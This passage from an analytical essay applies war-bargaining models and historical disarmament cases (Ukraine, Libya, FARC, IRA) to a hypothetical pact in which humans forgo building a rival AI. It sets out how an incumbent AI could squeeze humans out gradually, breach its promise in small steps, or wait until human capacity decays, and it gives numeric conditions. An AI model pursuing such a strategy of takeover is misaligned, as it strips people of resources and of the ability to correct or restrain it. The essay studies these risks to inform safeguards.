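and the AI gains the same small amount every year. With δ at 0.9, holding everything for ever is worth 10. If a war would cost humans 0.2, or 2% of that, the AI gains 0.002 a year. Humans who started with a share of 0.10 would lose half of it in 25 years, without ever facing a demand worth fighting over. If both sides valued next year at 0.99 and a war still cost 2% of the total, this would take 250 years. Near the end, humans would have so little that fighting would cost them more than they could hope to win, and they would give up the rest without a fight.

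The outcome changes when power is more or less sensitive to resources. Fearon uses the formula

q(x) = (1 − b)/2 + bx

Here q is kept between 0 and 1, and a larger b means that each extra piece of territory shifts the odds more. If b is above 1, the stronger side's gains lead to further gains. Suppose b is 1.5, δ and c are 0.9 and 0.2 as before, and humans start with a share of 0.40. The AI first demands about 0.005 more, and its demands grow every year. After 27 years humans hold 0.19, and their chance of winning has fallen from 35% to under 4%.

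If b is below 1, the weaker side can defend itself with few resources, and the two sides move towards a roughly equal division. With b at 0.5, humans would end up with a 0.46 share of resources almost regardless of where they started. Even with a share of only 0.10, they would have a 30% chance of winning a war, so the AI would have to give resources back to avoid one.

Fearon shows that these patterns hold even if the AI doesn't make all the demands. They hold for almost any way of bargaining in which either side can choose to fight each year, as long as the division keeps moving in one direction and each side would rather fight than accept some of the possible divisions forever. If b is high and the starting shares are unequal enough, the weaker side loses everything or nearly everything.

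Nobody knows which case fits an AI. Extra computing power might speed up research that makes all the other chips more useful, which would act like a high b. But a few people who could build a working rival might seriously threaten the AI with very few resources, which would act like a low b. The second possibility becomes less likely as humans lose the ability to build a rival.

Peace in Fearon's model also requires that the odds of winning a war not jump when one side makes a small concession. In his example, if crossing a river gives one state a big military advantage, the other may prefer war to giving up the first bit of land on the far bank. The last leading-edge chip factory might be like that riverbank for humans, because an AI that controlled it could stop depending on them. Powell finds that a small jump is often not enough to cause a war if war destroys a fixed share of the resources,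 but any jump can be enough when the side that wants more makes all the offers and both sides are very patient. Chadefaux adds that Fearon's result requires both sides to value the future equally. There is little reason to expect that of humans and an AI.

### Decay without any demand

In Fearon's model, the weaker side gets weaker only by giving something up, so it can fight over each demand before it loses any more power. Humans who had promised not to build a rival AI would get weaker even if the AI demanded nothing, because their chips would fail and their engineers would retire. There would be no particular day when refusing could save them. The AI could wait ten years and then make one large demand, when humans could no longer do much about it.

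Fearon's reasoning still helps to work out what humans should ask for at the start. Suppose their chance of winning next year is r times this year's, and the AI can revise their share every year. To accept peace, they need enough this year to make up for their weaker position next year. A simplified extension of his condition, which is not in his paper, gives

first-year share = p(1 − d) × (1 − δr)/(1 − δ)

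If human capacity doesn't decay, r is 1 and the share is 0.08, as in the table. With δ at 0.9, the share rises to 0.116 if humans retain 95% of their capacity each year, and to 0.224 if they retain 80%. So humans who foresee the decline should demand more at the beginning, and the AI would do better to grant this than to fight. After that, the humans' share would shrink by 5% a year in the first case and 20% in the second.

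In total, humans would get as much from this arrangement as they could expect from a war. But if people need the resources to live, a large share at the start is a poor substitute for a lasting one. If keeping everyone alive takes 0.05 of the pot, as in the earlier illustration, the human share would be too small after about 7 years at the faster rate and 17 at the slower one. People can store some resources, such as machines and grain, but not farmland that they no longer control.

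At that point the formula would also stop describing how people behave. People who can't survive on what the AI offers have nothing to lose by fighting, however poor their chances. The AI would have to take this into account, though by then a desperate attack might do it little harm.

### Why humans might sign anyway

Humans who expected all this might still be right to accept the deal, because otherwise they would have to fight an opponent that already had the advantage.

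Chadefaux's two-period threshold shows this if the roles are reversed, so that the AI is the growing side and humans have to decide whether to attack before it gets stronger. With δ at 0.9 and a war that costs humans 0.3, they should fight if the AI's later chance of winning will exceed

2.11 × (its chance now) + 0.033

If the AI's chance is 0.40 now, this rules out peace when that chance will later rise above about 0.88. If its chance starts at about 0.46 or higher, the threshold is above 1, so no later growth could make it worthwhile for humans to attack.

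Even these figures exaggerate the risk of war. If the AI's chance of winning is 0.88, humans who fought in the second period would expect 0.12 − 0.30, or −0.18. The formula uses that loss as their payoff from peace, although they could give in and get zero. With this corrected, a starting chance of about 0.32 for the AI is already enough to rule out a human attack.

A weak side has little to gain from fighting now. Humans with a 70% chance of winning would give up a lot by waiting until it fell to 10%. Humans who start at 10%, as in the main example, have much less to lose by waiting, so even a short period of peace can outweigh the loss. Such a deal is good only in the sense that refusing it would be worse.

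Powell's analysis suggests that the speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the shift in power is large and sudden enough, the growing side can make no believable offer that is as good as fighting now. For very patient sides, Powell's condition for a certain war is

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the fall in the declining side's chance of winning from one period to the next. With d at 0.20, Δ has to be above 0.25. Humans start with only 0.10, so even losing all of it overnight would not meet the condition.

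If a war would instead destroy only 0.05 of the pot, the threshold falls to about 0.053. Humans would then fight if they expected to lose their whole 0.10 next year, but not if they expected to lose a fifth of it, or 0.02. The following year's loss would be smaller still, so they might eventually lose almost everything without ever reaching a year in which fighting was clearly better.

A sudden collapse in human capacity would be more dangerous for the deal. If a rival AI needs 100,000 GPUs, humans could work out roughly when they would have too few. They would then have a strong reason to break their promise just before that date, and the AI would have a reason to attack before they broke it.

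Peace isn't guaranteed even when Powell's condition isn't met, because the condition assumes that the growing side will later take no more than it could get by fighting. An AI that makes all the offers would take more. For humans to accept a deal, the share they need in the first year must then be below 1, since the AI can't give away more than everything. If humans value next year 99% as much as this year and retain 95% of their capacity, the formula gives a share of about 0.48, which is possible. If they retain 80%, it gives 1.66, which is not. So very patient humans might reject a deal if they would weaken quickly, but accept it if they would weaken more slowly.

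Even then, a war would have to solve the problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) argue in *The Armed Peace* that large, rapid shifts in power are necessary for this kind of war but not sufficient. They point out that 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total victory. If both sides survive and one can still grow stronger, the war may not have solved the problem. This difficulty would be severe for humans fighting an AI. Destroying half of the AI's data centres might delay its growth by a few years, but a saved copy could begin again, and humans would have used up much of their capacity in the attack.

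### Limiting the AI's growth

Humans might try to include a limit on the AI's growth in the deal. Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities and restricting the ability of AI systems to improve other AI systems. He says an AI would resist because almost any goal is easier to achieve with greater abilities, so a right to improve itself could become one of the main disputes between the two sides. He sees no obvious compromise, since even a little self-improvement would shift some power to the AI. He thinks a dispute over an off-switch would be similarly difficult, because an AI that accepted one would become less powerful.

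Fearon's result suggests that compromise may be easier than Goldstein expects. Rational sides can agree to a small shift in power, as long as it doesn't cause a jump in either side's odds of winning a conflict. The greater worry for humans is that they might agree to one small shift after another until there is nothing left to bargain over.

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises a more hopeful argument from an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs. They distinguish economic growth, which a state can't easily stop, from military investment, which it chooses. If a state could see that an opponent was about to make a military investment that would greatly shift power, it would attack first. The opponent knows this and doesn't invest, so there is peace. So war requires some uncertainty about what the opponent is doing.

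An AI's self-improvement is closer to an investment than to ordinary growth, so in principle humans could deter it. They would need to be able to attack and to detect the self-improvement, but training a better model looks much like other work in a data centre. In the first years they might meet both conditions, at least partly. Later, the AI could improve itself openly because nobody would be strong enough to stop it. A limit on growth would therefore depend on the same human leverage it was supposed to protect.

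### Punishing a breach by building a rival

Humans could tell the AI that if it breaks its promise, they will break theirs and build a rival. This threat works only if they can finish the rival before the AI completes a breach that can't be undone, such as killing everyone or taking over the last places where people could build one. Some breaches are reversible. For example, the AI could later return a power station it had seized.

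This gives a simple enforcement condition. It is a deliberate simplification of the problem, and none of the works discussed here states it:

rebuilding time < time the AI needs to complete a breach that cannot be undone

If humans take a while to notice the breach, that time has to be added to the left side.

Suppose rebuilding takes 6 months at the start of the deal, humans need 3 months to recognise a breach, and the AI needs 24 months to complete one. Humans then have 15 months to spare. As before, rebuilding might take 2 months longer for every year they abstain. The time the AI needs might also halve every four years. The table shows how long the threat would last in each case.

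| | Rebuilding time stays at 6 months | Rebuilding time grows by 2 months a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI always needs 24 months | Indefinitely | 7.5 years |
| The AI's time halves every four years | 5.7 years | 2.8 years |

If the AI kept improving, preserving human capacity perfectly would prolong the threat but not make it permanent. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the threat would last 5.7 years instead of 2.8.

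The AI could also avoid the condition by breaking its promise in small steps. It might take one mine this year and one town the next, each of which it could return. Humans would usually have good reasons not to build a second dangerous AI over the loss of one town. Fearon argues that nobody can credibly threaten war over a small enough loss. Leventoğlu and Slantchev identify a related weakness in threats to fight a long war. Both sides want to settle as soon as they can, so neither can convince the other that it would keep fighting, and an attacker may expect to escape most of the losses a long war would bring.

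The enforcement condition also conflicts with the earlier test for the human promise. The AI could safely accept that promise only if rebuilding took longer than the AI needed to detect the work and stop it. But if the AI can always stop a rival in time, it can also stop one that humans start building because the AI has broken its own promise.

Both promises might still be enforceable if the AI's ability to stop a rival depended on human cooperation. Suppose rebuilding takes 12 months, and the AI needs 8 months to find and stop a project while it has inspectors in human laboratories, but 20 months without them. While the deal held, the AI would stop any secret project before humans could finish it. If the AI broke its promise, humans could expel the inspectors and finish a rival before the AI stopped them. This would work only while the AI was weak enough to need the inspectors.

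## What happened to groups and states that disarmed in return for promises?

In the models of shrinking leverage, a side that gives up its weapons can no longer make the other side keep its promises. Many rebel groups and a few states have taken that risk, and their opponents sometimes, but not always, took advantage of it.

### Rebels who give up their armies

The closest general evidence comes from civil wars. Between 1940 and 1990, only 20% of them ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter attributes the difference to what happens to the armies. States that make peace can withdraw behind their borders and keep their forces, but the sides in a civil war have to share a country, so they must disband their separate armies with no neutral police or courts to protect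 them. They can then neither enforce the rest of the deal nor survive an attack. Disarming in small steps only postpones the problem, because each side eventually becomes too weak to defend itself, and its opponent can wait for that moment.

Walter quotes Robert Mugabe, who led rebels against the white government of Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe). Mugabe said he would rather control the army while his enemy Ian Smith held every seat in parliament than hold a majority in parliament while Smith controlled the army.

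She tested the theory on 41 civil wars. The sides negotiated seriously in 17 of them, and 8 of these ended in a settlement that stopped the war for at least five years. Outside powers promised to protect the sides in 6 wars, all of which ended in a settlement, compared with only 2 of the other 35. That comparison exaggerates the effect of guarantees, since 24 of the 35 had no serious negotiations that a guarantee could have helped. Among the 17 wars with serious negotiations, all 6 with guarantees ended in a settlement, as did 2 of the 11 without. If guarantees made no difference, the chance of all 6 falling among the 8 settlements would be about 1 in 440.

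The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit the theory fairly well. Neither side in either war had a proper army of its own to disband, so neither had to face a period of weakness.

But the perfect record partly reflects how Walter classified the wars. She counted very large foreign forces as a guarantee if they brought peace, which partly assumes the result. She also classified Vietnam and Laos as having no guarantee, though outside forces were there until after the agreement, when they left and fighting resumed. Five years is also a short test. Lebanon's 1976 agreement counts as a success, although historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. Sudan's 1972 agreement rested partly on a personal guarantee from Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia, whom army officers overthrew two years later. In 1983 Sudan's president abolished the southern regional government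 that the agreement had created, and the war began again.

Later research supports a weaker version of the finding. Walter's book *Committing to Peace* (2002), which extends the period to 1992, reports that 62% of negotiations led to a signed deal, but that the sides never carried out almost half of those deals. Page Fortna, interviewed by Legatis in *Warts and All, Peacekeeping Works* (2011), finds that peacekeepers halve the risk of a return to war. Her estimate is less likely than Walter's to reflect outsiders choosing easy cases, because she first studied where peacekeepers go and found that they tend to go to the harder ones (*Does Peacekeeping Keep the Peace?*, 2004). Walter, Howard and Fortna find the same link across many studies in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), but warn about the limits of the data. Whether peacekeepers help the sides reach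 a settlement in the first place is less certain, and the essay *Peacekeeping* calls that hope closer to wishful thinking than reality.

Humans who promised not to build a rival AI would be somewhere between a state that signs an arms treaty and a rebel group that disarms. They might keep their territory and ordinary weapons, as such states do, but they would give up the one weapon that might defeat their opponent.

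### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. By June 1996 Ukraine had sent them all to Russia. In return it received fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money for dismantling missiles, and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

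The three governments did not promise to defend Ukraine, which is why American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" instead of "guarantees". If anyone attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three would ask the UN Security Council to act, but Russia has a veto there. According to Walter, an outside guarantee is believable when the guarantor has its own interest in keeping it, is willing and able to use enough force, and shows this in advance, for instance by stationing troops. Britain and the United States did not offer to use force or station troops, and Russia, the third signatory, was the country Ukraine most needed protection from.

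Russia seized Crimea in 2014, twenty years after signing the Budapest Memorandum, and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. President Putin suggested in 2014 that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, with which Russia had signed nothing. His foreign minister later said that Russia's only obligation under the memorandum was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia and sent Ukraine weapons, but did not send troops to fight.

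Analysts disagree about whether Ukraine lost a usable deterrent. Ukrainian forces guarded the missiles, but Moscow held the launch codes. The missiles had been built to reach America and were badly suited to nearby targets, and Ukraine had no factory that could maintain or replace the warheads. However, Ukrainian engineers had designed and built some of the missiles and their guidance systems, and some analysts thought Ukraine could have gained working control within a year or two.

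The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the nuclear weapons on its territory, because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. Steven Miller replied in the same issue that a Ukrainian arsenal would make war more likely. Ukraine's economy was collapsing at the time, and trying to take control of the warheads could have ended all Western help or provoked a Russian attack before Ukraine succeeded.

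If the sceptics are right about the codes, Ukraine is an even closer parallel to the human promise. It gave up the chance to have a working deterrent in a year or two, and other governments paid for this because they feared it might succeed. Humans would also be trading away an ability to build something. But Ukraine's disarmament was much harder to reverse than a pause in AI research would be, because the warheads were in Russia and Ukraine could not make new ones without first building an industry.

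Ukraine's ordinary forces also decayed, though no treaty required it. In March 2014 the acting defence minister told parliament that only about 6,000 of the country's 41,000 ground troops were ready for combat. Russia took Crimea almost without fighting. By 2022 Ukraine had rebuilt its army, which stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv without nuclear weapons. Ukraine's experience is therefore an argument against neglecting other defences as well as against giving up nuclear warheads.

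### Libya

In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, but was probably years from having a weapon. American aircraft took the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee. Starting again would have been very hard, because Libya had relied on foreign suppliers, and governments were breaking up Khan's network.

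In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. The negotiators had indicated to Gaddafi that they wanted him to change his policies and were not trying to overthrow him, but no treaty included this and nobody promised to protect him.

Libyans rose against Gaddafi in February 2011. His forces advanced on Benghazi, and in March the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. Aircraft from NATO countries and their partners attacked his army for seven months, until rebels captured and killed him. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the Americans had talked Libya into disarming so that they could attack it.

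There are good reasons to think that the 2011 intervention in Libya was unconnected to Gaddafi's 2003 agreement to disarm. The intervention was a response to an unforeseen uprising. France, which pressed hardest for it, had not been part of the 2003 talks, and both the American president and the British prime minister had changed. Western governments had kept the promises they actually made and had done business with Gaddafi for years. He had also broken the deal himself, as inspectors later confirmed that he had kept some undeclared chemical shells. Even if he had kept his nuclear programme, it was at such an early stage that it might not have produced a bomb by 2011.

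These points rule out a plot, but disarming may still have mattered. Governments rarely bomb a country that might retaliate with a nuclear weapon, so NATO would probably have done much less if Gaddafi had possessed one. His disarmament made attacking him safer once Western leaders had a reason to, though it wasn't the reason they attacked. How much safer depends on whether he would otherwise have had a bomb by then, which is doubtful.

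### The FARC in Colombia

The FARC, Colombia's largest guerrilla army, made peace with the government in 2016 after about fifty years of war. Its fighters handed almost 9,000 weapons to the United Nations, and artists melted the metal down for monuments. Guns are easy to buy in Colombia, but it would be harder to reassemble an army from thousands of people who have dispersed and found other work.

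The government promised the former fighters protection and help in starting civilian lives. It also promised ten seats in Congress until 2026, a special court with lighter sentences for people who confessed, and large-scale land reform. No foreign power promised to fight for the FARC. The UN Security Council set up a mission to verify parts of the deal, and Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2017 that the state had to carry out the deal in good faith for three presidential terms.

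Infobae's *La ONU critica la falta de detalles del gobierno colombiano* (2026) reports that by 26 September 2026 the UN mission had verified 501 killings of former FARC fighters since the peace deal was signed, along with 185 attempted killings and 56 forced disappearances. About 13,000 people left the FARC under the deal, so nearly 4% of them have been killed.

Semana's *Colombia propone un cambio radical para ajustar el mandato de la Misión* (2026) quotes Colombia's foreign minister as saying that the country had 132,930 homicides between July 2016 and August 2026. This is about 25 a year per 100,000 people. The rate for former fighters is around 390, roughly 15 times as high. Not all of the difference is due to their past, because most are men and many live where armed groups still fight each other.

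The number of killings has gone up and down. Blu Radio's *ONU alerta sobre avances desiguales en diálogos de paz* reports 45 in 2025, 36% more than the year before. Blu Radio's *ONU pide fortalecer la implementación del acuerdo de paz* (2026) reports 13 in the first nine months of 2026, six of them in August. Attempted killings had already reached 15, up from 5 in 2025. Prosecutors have mostly blamed other armed groups, including former comrades who rejected the deal or went back to war, so the state's failure has been in not protecting the victims.

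The government has carried out the other terms unevenly. According to the United Nations (2026), it had delivered almost 370,000 hectares of land to peasants, rural women and victims by mid-June, or 12% of the promised 3 million. Fewer than a third of those hectares came with a full title. At the average pace since 2016, delivering the rest would take about another 70 years. The government had done better at giving formal titles to people who already worked their land, covering 4.1 million of a promised 7 million hectares. Rural poverty, on a measure that includes schooling and housing, fell from 38.6% in 2018 to 22.4% in 2025, though not all of that fall was due to the peace deal. More than 11,000 former fighters were still in the reintegration programme.

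In August 2026 Abelardo de la Espriella became president of Colombia. He ended his predecessor's talks with other armed groups, and his government asked the Security Council to stop verifying the land reform, which the Council agreed to do on 30 October. According to Xinhua's *Security Council renews mandate of UN Verification Mission in Colombia* (2026), the mission will now cover only the reintegration and security of former fighters. Infobae's *ONU renovó hasta 2027 la Misión de Verificación en Colombia* (2026) notes that in 2025 the Council had already removed the special court's sentences and the terms on ethnic minorities from the mission's mandate.

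The Cuban outlet TV Santiago, in *ONU divulgará avances de implementación de Acuerdo de Paz en Colombia* (2026), also reports that the draft 2027 budget would cut the court's funds by over 20% and the reintegration agency's by 30 to 40%. Cuba helped broker the original deal, so its state media are not a neutral source. But Blu Radio's account of the UN report also mentions uncertainty about who will pay for reintegration.

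The government says it will meet its legal obligations and that land policy is a matter for Colombian institutions. It also says the agreement failed to bring peace. Its ambassador to the UN said illegal armed groups had 29,004 members in 2026, up from 20,420 in 2016. In the same month, its foreign minister put the 2016 number at 6,000. The difference is about the size of the old FARC, which the ambassador may have counted and the minister may have left out. Either way, other groups have more than replaced the disarmed FARC.

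A party to the agreement persuaded the monitor to stop checking one of its largest promises, without having to break the promise openly. The FARC could once have backed its objections with an army, but its former members now have to rely on lawyers, politicians and the chance that a later government will be friendlier.

### The IRA in Northern Ireland

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 largely ended thirty years of violence over British rule in Northern Ireland. The parties agreed to use any influence they had to get armed groups to give up their weapons within about two years. The Irish Republican Army, the largest group fighting to end British rule, took more than seven years. It put its first batch of weapons out of use in October 2001 and finished in September 2005. An international commission under a retired Canadian general, John de Chastelain, supervised the work, with a Catholic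 priest and a Methodist minister as witnesses.

In return, the British government released prisoners, reformed the police and reduced its military presence. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, gained a place in a government shared by unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The agreement also allows Northern Ireland to leave the United Kingdom if a majority votes for it.

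The IRA received much of what it had been promised before it gave up any weapons. Sinn Féin had ministers from December 1999, and nearly all the prisoners were free by the summer of 2000. By the time the IRA finished disarming, it had to trust the British government for only a few things, mainly the end of the army's long deployment, which came in 2007. Receiving concessions first protected the IRA but nearly ruined the agreement. Unionists didn't want to govern with a party whose allies still had guns, and after the shared government broke down in October 2002, the British government ran Northern Ireland directly until May 2007.

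In Northern Ireland, votes and a veto replaced the weapons as leverage. The largest unionist and nationalist parties have to govern together, and if either the first minister or the deputy first minister resigns, the other also loses office. Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander, used this power when he resigned as deputy first minister in January 2017, which left Northern Ireland without a government for three years. The main unionist party did much the same from 2022 to 2024. Either side can therefore do the other serious harm without killing anyone. The Irish government also has a treaty with Britain that covers the agreement, and American politicians have repeatedly pressed London to respect it.

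Mugabe thought seats in parliament were worthless to a side that had lost its army. Seats were worth more in Northern Ireland because British ministers and soldiers mostly obeyed the law, and because Sinn Féin could keep winning votes. Britain also had little to gain from cheating. It had said publicly in the early 1990s that it had no selfish interest in keeping Northern Ireland, and a return to war would have been expensive.

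Small republican groups that rejected the settlement have continued to kill people, though far fewer than before. The IRA may not have disarmed completely. In 2015 the British government assessed that the organisation still existed in a much reduced form and had access to some weapons, but that its leaders were committed to politics. The IRA could also have bought more weapons. So the disarmament was reversible, and it lasted mainly because the IRA's members did better without a war.

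### Did betrayal follow from lost leverage?

| Who disarmed | How hard it was to rearm | Who could enforce the promise | Leverage that remained | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine | Very hard | The US and Britain, without a duty to fight | A neglected army, later foreign weapons | Russian invasions after 20 and 28 years |
| Libya | Very hard | Nobody | Oil and help against terrorism | Western intervention after 7 years |
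| FARC | Guns easy, organisation hard | Colombian courts, UN monitors | Seats in Congress until 2026, some risk of renewed war | Partial compliance, 501 killings |
| IRA | Fairly easy | British, Irish and American governments | Votes and a veto over local government | Settlement largely held |

The pattern in the table fits the theory that parties keep their promises while the other side has leverage over them. But four cases chosen because they are well known can't prove the theory, and other cases count against it.

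Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory, and received the same assurances in Budapest on the same day as Ukraine. Russia has invaded neither. Belarus became a close Russian ally, and Kazakhstan avoided an open break with Moscow. All three countries lost the same kind of leverage, so that loss alone can't explain why Russia attacked only Ukraine. Russia's opposition to Ukraine's turn towards the West has to be part of the explanation.

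The FARC had suffered a worse betrayal earlier, while it was still armed. During a ceasefire in the 1980s, it helped found a political party, the Patriotic Union. Paramilitaries, drug traffickers and members of the security forces murdered or abducted thousands of the party's members. Colombia's special peace court counts 5,733 victims between 1984 and 2016. The FARC's thousands of armed fighters in the countryside could not protect politicians in the towns, and the group's attacks may have given the killers an excuse.

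The stronger side needs both a motive and an opportunity to break its promise, and disarming mostly affects the opportunity. Russia had little reason to invade Ukraine in 1996, when it would have been easiest, and Western governments had no wish to remove Gaddafi in 2006. A disarmed country can therefore be safe for a long time without the promise becoming any more reliable. If, for illustration, the stronger side had a 3% chance each year of acquiring a strong reason to break its promise, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 years would be 46%.

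The motive to go back on a promise often came with a new leader. Boris Yeltsin signed the Budapest Memorandum, and Vladimir Putin broke it. The Western leaders who bombed Libya were not the ones who had made the deal with Gaddafi. In Colombia, the president who asked the UN to narrow its mandate was the third to take office since the peace agreement was signed.

The famous cases also make disarming look worse than it usually turns out. People cite Ukraine and Libya because they ended badly, and hardly anyone writes about Kazakhstan. Walter's list of civil wars leaves out El Salvador because its peace treaty was too recent for her five-year test. The rebels there disarmed in 1992, became a political party, and won the presidency in 2009. But there is also a bias in the opposite direction. Groups that expect betrayal usually keep their weapons, so the ones that disarmed had, on average, better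 reasons to trust the other side than the ones that refused.

### What does not carry over to an AI

The weaker side in these cases usually had a third party to turn to. A judge in Bogotá can order the Colombian government to obey the agreement, and ministers may lose their jobs if they ignore the order. Sinn Féin could appeal to voters, to Dublin and to Washington. Ukraine received weapons from countries that wanted to stop Russia. Gaddafi, who fared worst, had almost nobody to turn to. Humans who had fallen far behind an incumbent AI would be closer to his position, with no court or outside power to appeal to.

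A government that breaks a promise to one opponent may lose the trust of others. North Korea has cited Libya as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons, so the intervention in Libya made later deals harder for the United States. An AI would face a similar problem only if it still needed agreements with somebody who would find out about the broken promise.

The stronger side also often wanted something it could get only through peace with the weaker side. Britain saved money and lives when the IRA stopped fighting. Colombia gains from former fighters who work and pay taxes. An AI that no longer needed human labour would gain much less from peace.

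The order in which the IRA and the British government kept their promises would suit humans, because they could receive most of what the AI had promised before giving up their capacity to build a rival. But the British government was in no danger of losing everything if the IRA used its remaining weapons. An AI that feared a rival might be in that danger, so it would be less willing to wait for humans to give up that capacity.

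Rearming would also be harder. If the British government had broken its word in 2006, a few hundred people with smuggled rifles could have restarted the war in Northern Ireland, but a group that small couldn't restart a closed chip industry. Ukraine and Libya are closer comparisons because they gave up something they couldn't easily replace, and both eventually came under attack.

An AI faces no elections, so the AI that made a promise might still be in charge decades later with the same goals, unless it had changed itself or built a successor with different aims. That stability would remove a common reason governments break promises, but it would help humans only if the AI's goals favoured keeping the deal. Russia had little reason to attack Ukraine for most of the twenty years after the Budapest Memorandum, whereas an AI that could use the land and energy set aside for people would have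 a motive to break its promise from the first day.

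## What could hold the AI to the deal after the capacity has faded?

An AI that would gain by breaking its promise will keep it only if it wants to or if something prevents it from breaking it. Humans could try to arrange a restraint in advance, and the AI might have its own reasons to help. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) links unenforceable treaties to a higher risk of war, so an AI that wanted to avoid war would gain from making its promise believable.

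*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents a two-period model of this problem. After the first period, humans can halt the AI's growth and keep the existing terms. They do so whenever they expect worse terms later, even if some division of the gains from growth would have left both sides better off. If the AI can bind itself beforehand to a particular share for humans, humans halt growth only when no such division exists. But the two sides also have to bargain over how to bind the AI, and humans would get a worse arrangement if they waited until the AI was stronger. So humans would need to set up most safeguards early, while they could still build a rival.

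### Keeping a limited reserve

The most direct safeguard is to keep part of the rival-building capacity. In the earlier examples, a rival needed 100,000 GPUs and 300 experienced people. If 3.6% of GPUs failed each year, a stock of 210,000 would still contain about 100,000 working ones after 20 years. If 5% of the staff left each year, the reserve would have to train 15 replacements a year. The staff would need practice on real machines, so the AI would have to allow some training of models large enough to learn from but too small to threaten it.

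The reserve would have to be slow enough for the AI to stop a secret rebuild, but fast enough for humans to punish a breach. Combining the earlier conditions for the two promises gives a window:

AI's time to detect and stop a rebuild < rebuilding time < AI's time to complete a breach − humans' time to notice it

Humans would expel the inspectors after a breach, so they must also be able to finish the rival before the AI could find and stop it without inspectors. In the earlier examples, the AI needed 8 months to find and stop a project if it had inspectors and 20 months if it didn't. A breach took it 24 months, and humans needed 3 months to notice, which left them 21 months to respond. The rival must therefore take more than 8 months to build but less than 20, the shorter of the humans' two deadlines. A reserve that could produce a rival in 12 months would satisfy both sides.

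The table shows what happens if the AI becomes faster at everything while humans still take 3 months to notice a breach.

| Speed of the AI | Rebuilding must take more than | Rebuilding must take less than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As at the start | 8 months | 20 months |
| Twice as fast | 4 months | 9 months |
| Six times as fast | 1.3 months | 1 month |

Once the AI is twice as fast, the 12-month reserve is too slow. Humans could try to shorten the rebuilding time to under 9 months, but xAI, with far better access to chips and staff, took about 19 months to build a leading model. The AI would also have to accept the extra preparation, which it might see as the start of a breach. At six times the original speed, no rebuilding time satisfies both conditions. If the AI's speed doubled every four years, it would reach that point after about ten years.

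The window is narrower if the AI wants to be fairly certain of catching a secret project. Suppose it has a 20% chance of noticing one in any month, even with inspectors, and then needs 4 months to stop it. It needs 14 months to have a 95% chance of noticing the project, so rebuilding has to take at least 18 months. The window is then only 18 to 20 months, even at the start.

A reserve might also give the AI a reason to attack. If the AI could destroy the reserve in a day, it would start any breach by doing so, and humans would have nothing left to respond with. Humans could spread the reserve over many sites, each able to build a rival by itself. If the AI had an independent 90% chance of destroying each site, it would have a 59% chance of destroying all of them if there were five, but only a 12% chance if there were twenty. Twenty complete reserves would need 2 million GPUs and 6,000 experienced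 people, which is more than humans had at the start of the earlier examples. Secret sites would be safer, but the AI couldn't check whether humans were using them.

The people who ran the reserve would hold everyone else's leverage, and the AI might offer them a private deal. In a computed example by Mohseni, a small elite controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI cares nothing for people, the elite stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent. Long before then, everyone else needs the AI to care about them. Many countries would therefore want a share in controlling the reserve, though this would make it harder to decide quickly when to use it.

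### Exchanging in small steps

Humans could give up their capacity in stages and require a concession from the AI at each one. Each time they crushed 50,000 GPUs, for example, the AI might dismantle a weapons factory, or hand a power station to human operators and remove its own controls. Schelling argued for small steps because neither side then loses much if the other cheats. But if the AI can easily reverse its concessions, it can wait until humans have made all of theirs and then reverse its own.

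Each step the AI takes therefore has to require more resources to reverse than the AI would gain by reversing it. This is hard to arrange if the AI's output keeps growing. Suppose that at the time of the deal, rebuilding the weapons factory would take 2% of the AI's yearly output. If that output grew by 20% a year, rebuilding would take about 0.3% of it after ten years and 0.05% after twenty. So even a concession the AI made honestly could stop mattering.

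Another difficulty comes at the end of the exchange. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses it using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. When two players meet repeatedly, each may stay honest because the other could retaliate in the next round. But if they know there will be exactly ten rounds, each gains by cheating in the tenth because no retaliation can follow. In theory, this removes the reason for honesty in the ninth round, and so on back to the first.

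Players in a repeated game can keep cooperating if they don't know which round will be the last. But sometimes one side becomes so strong that both can see the game is over. The page's example is the European powers that drove Native American tribes off land promised to them by treaty, once the tribes could no longer resist.

Humans would do better never to complete the exchange. They could agree to destroy most of their chips in stages but keep the last batch indefinitely as a limited reserve. The AI would get less reassurance than it wanted, so it would offer less in return. And because the last 100,000 GPUs in the earlier example are worth much more than the first 900,000, the AI might consider the exchange a poor bargain if humans kept them.

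### Getting most of the payment at the start

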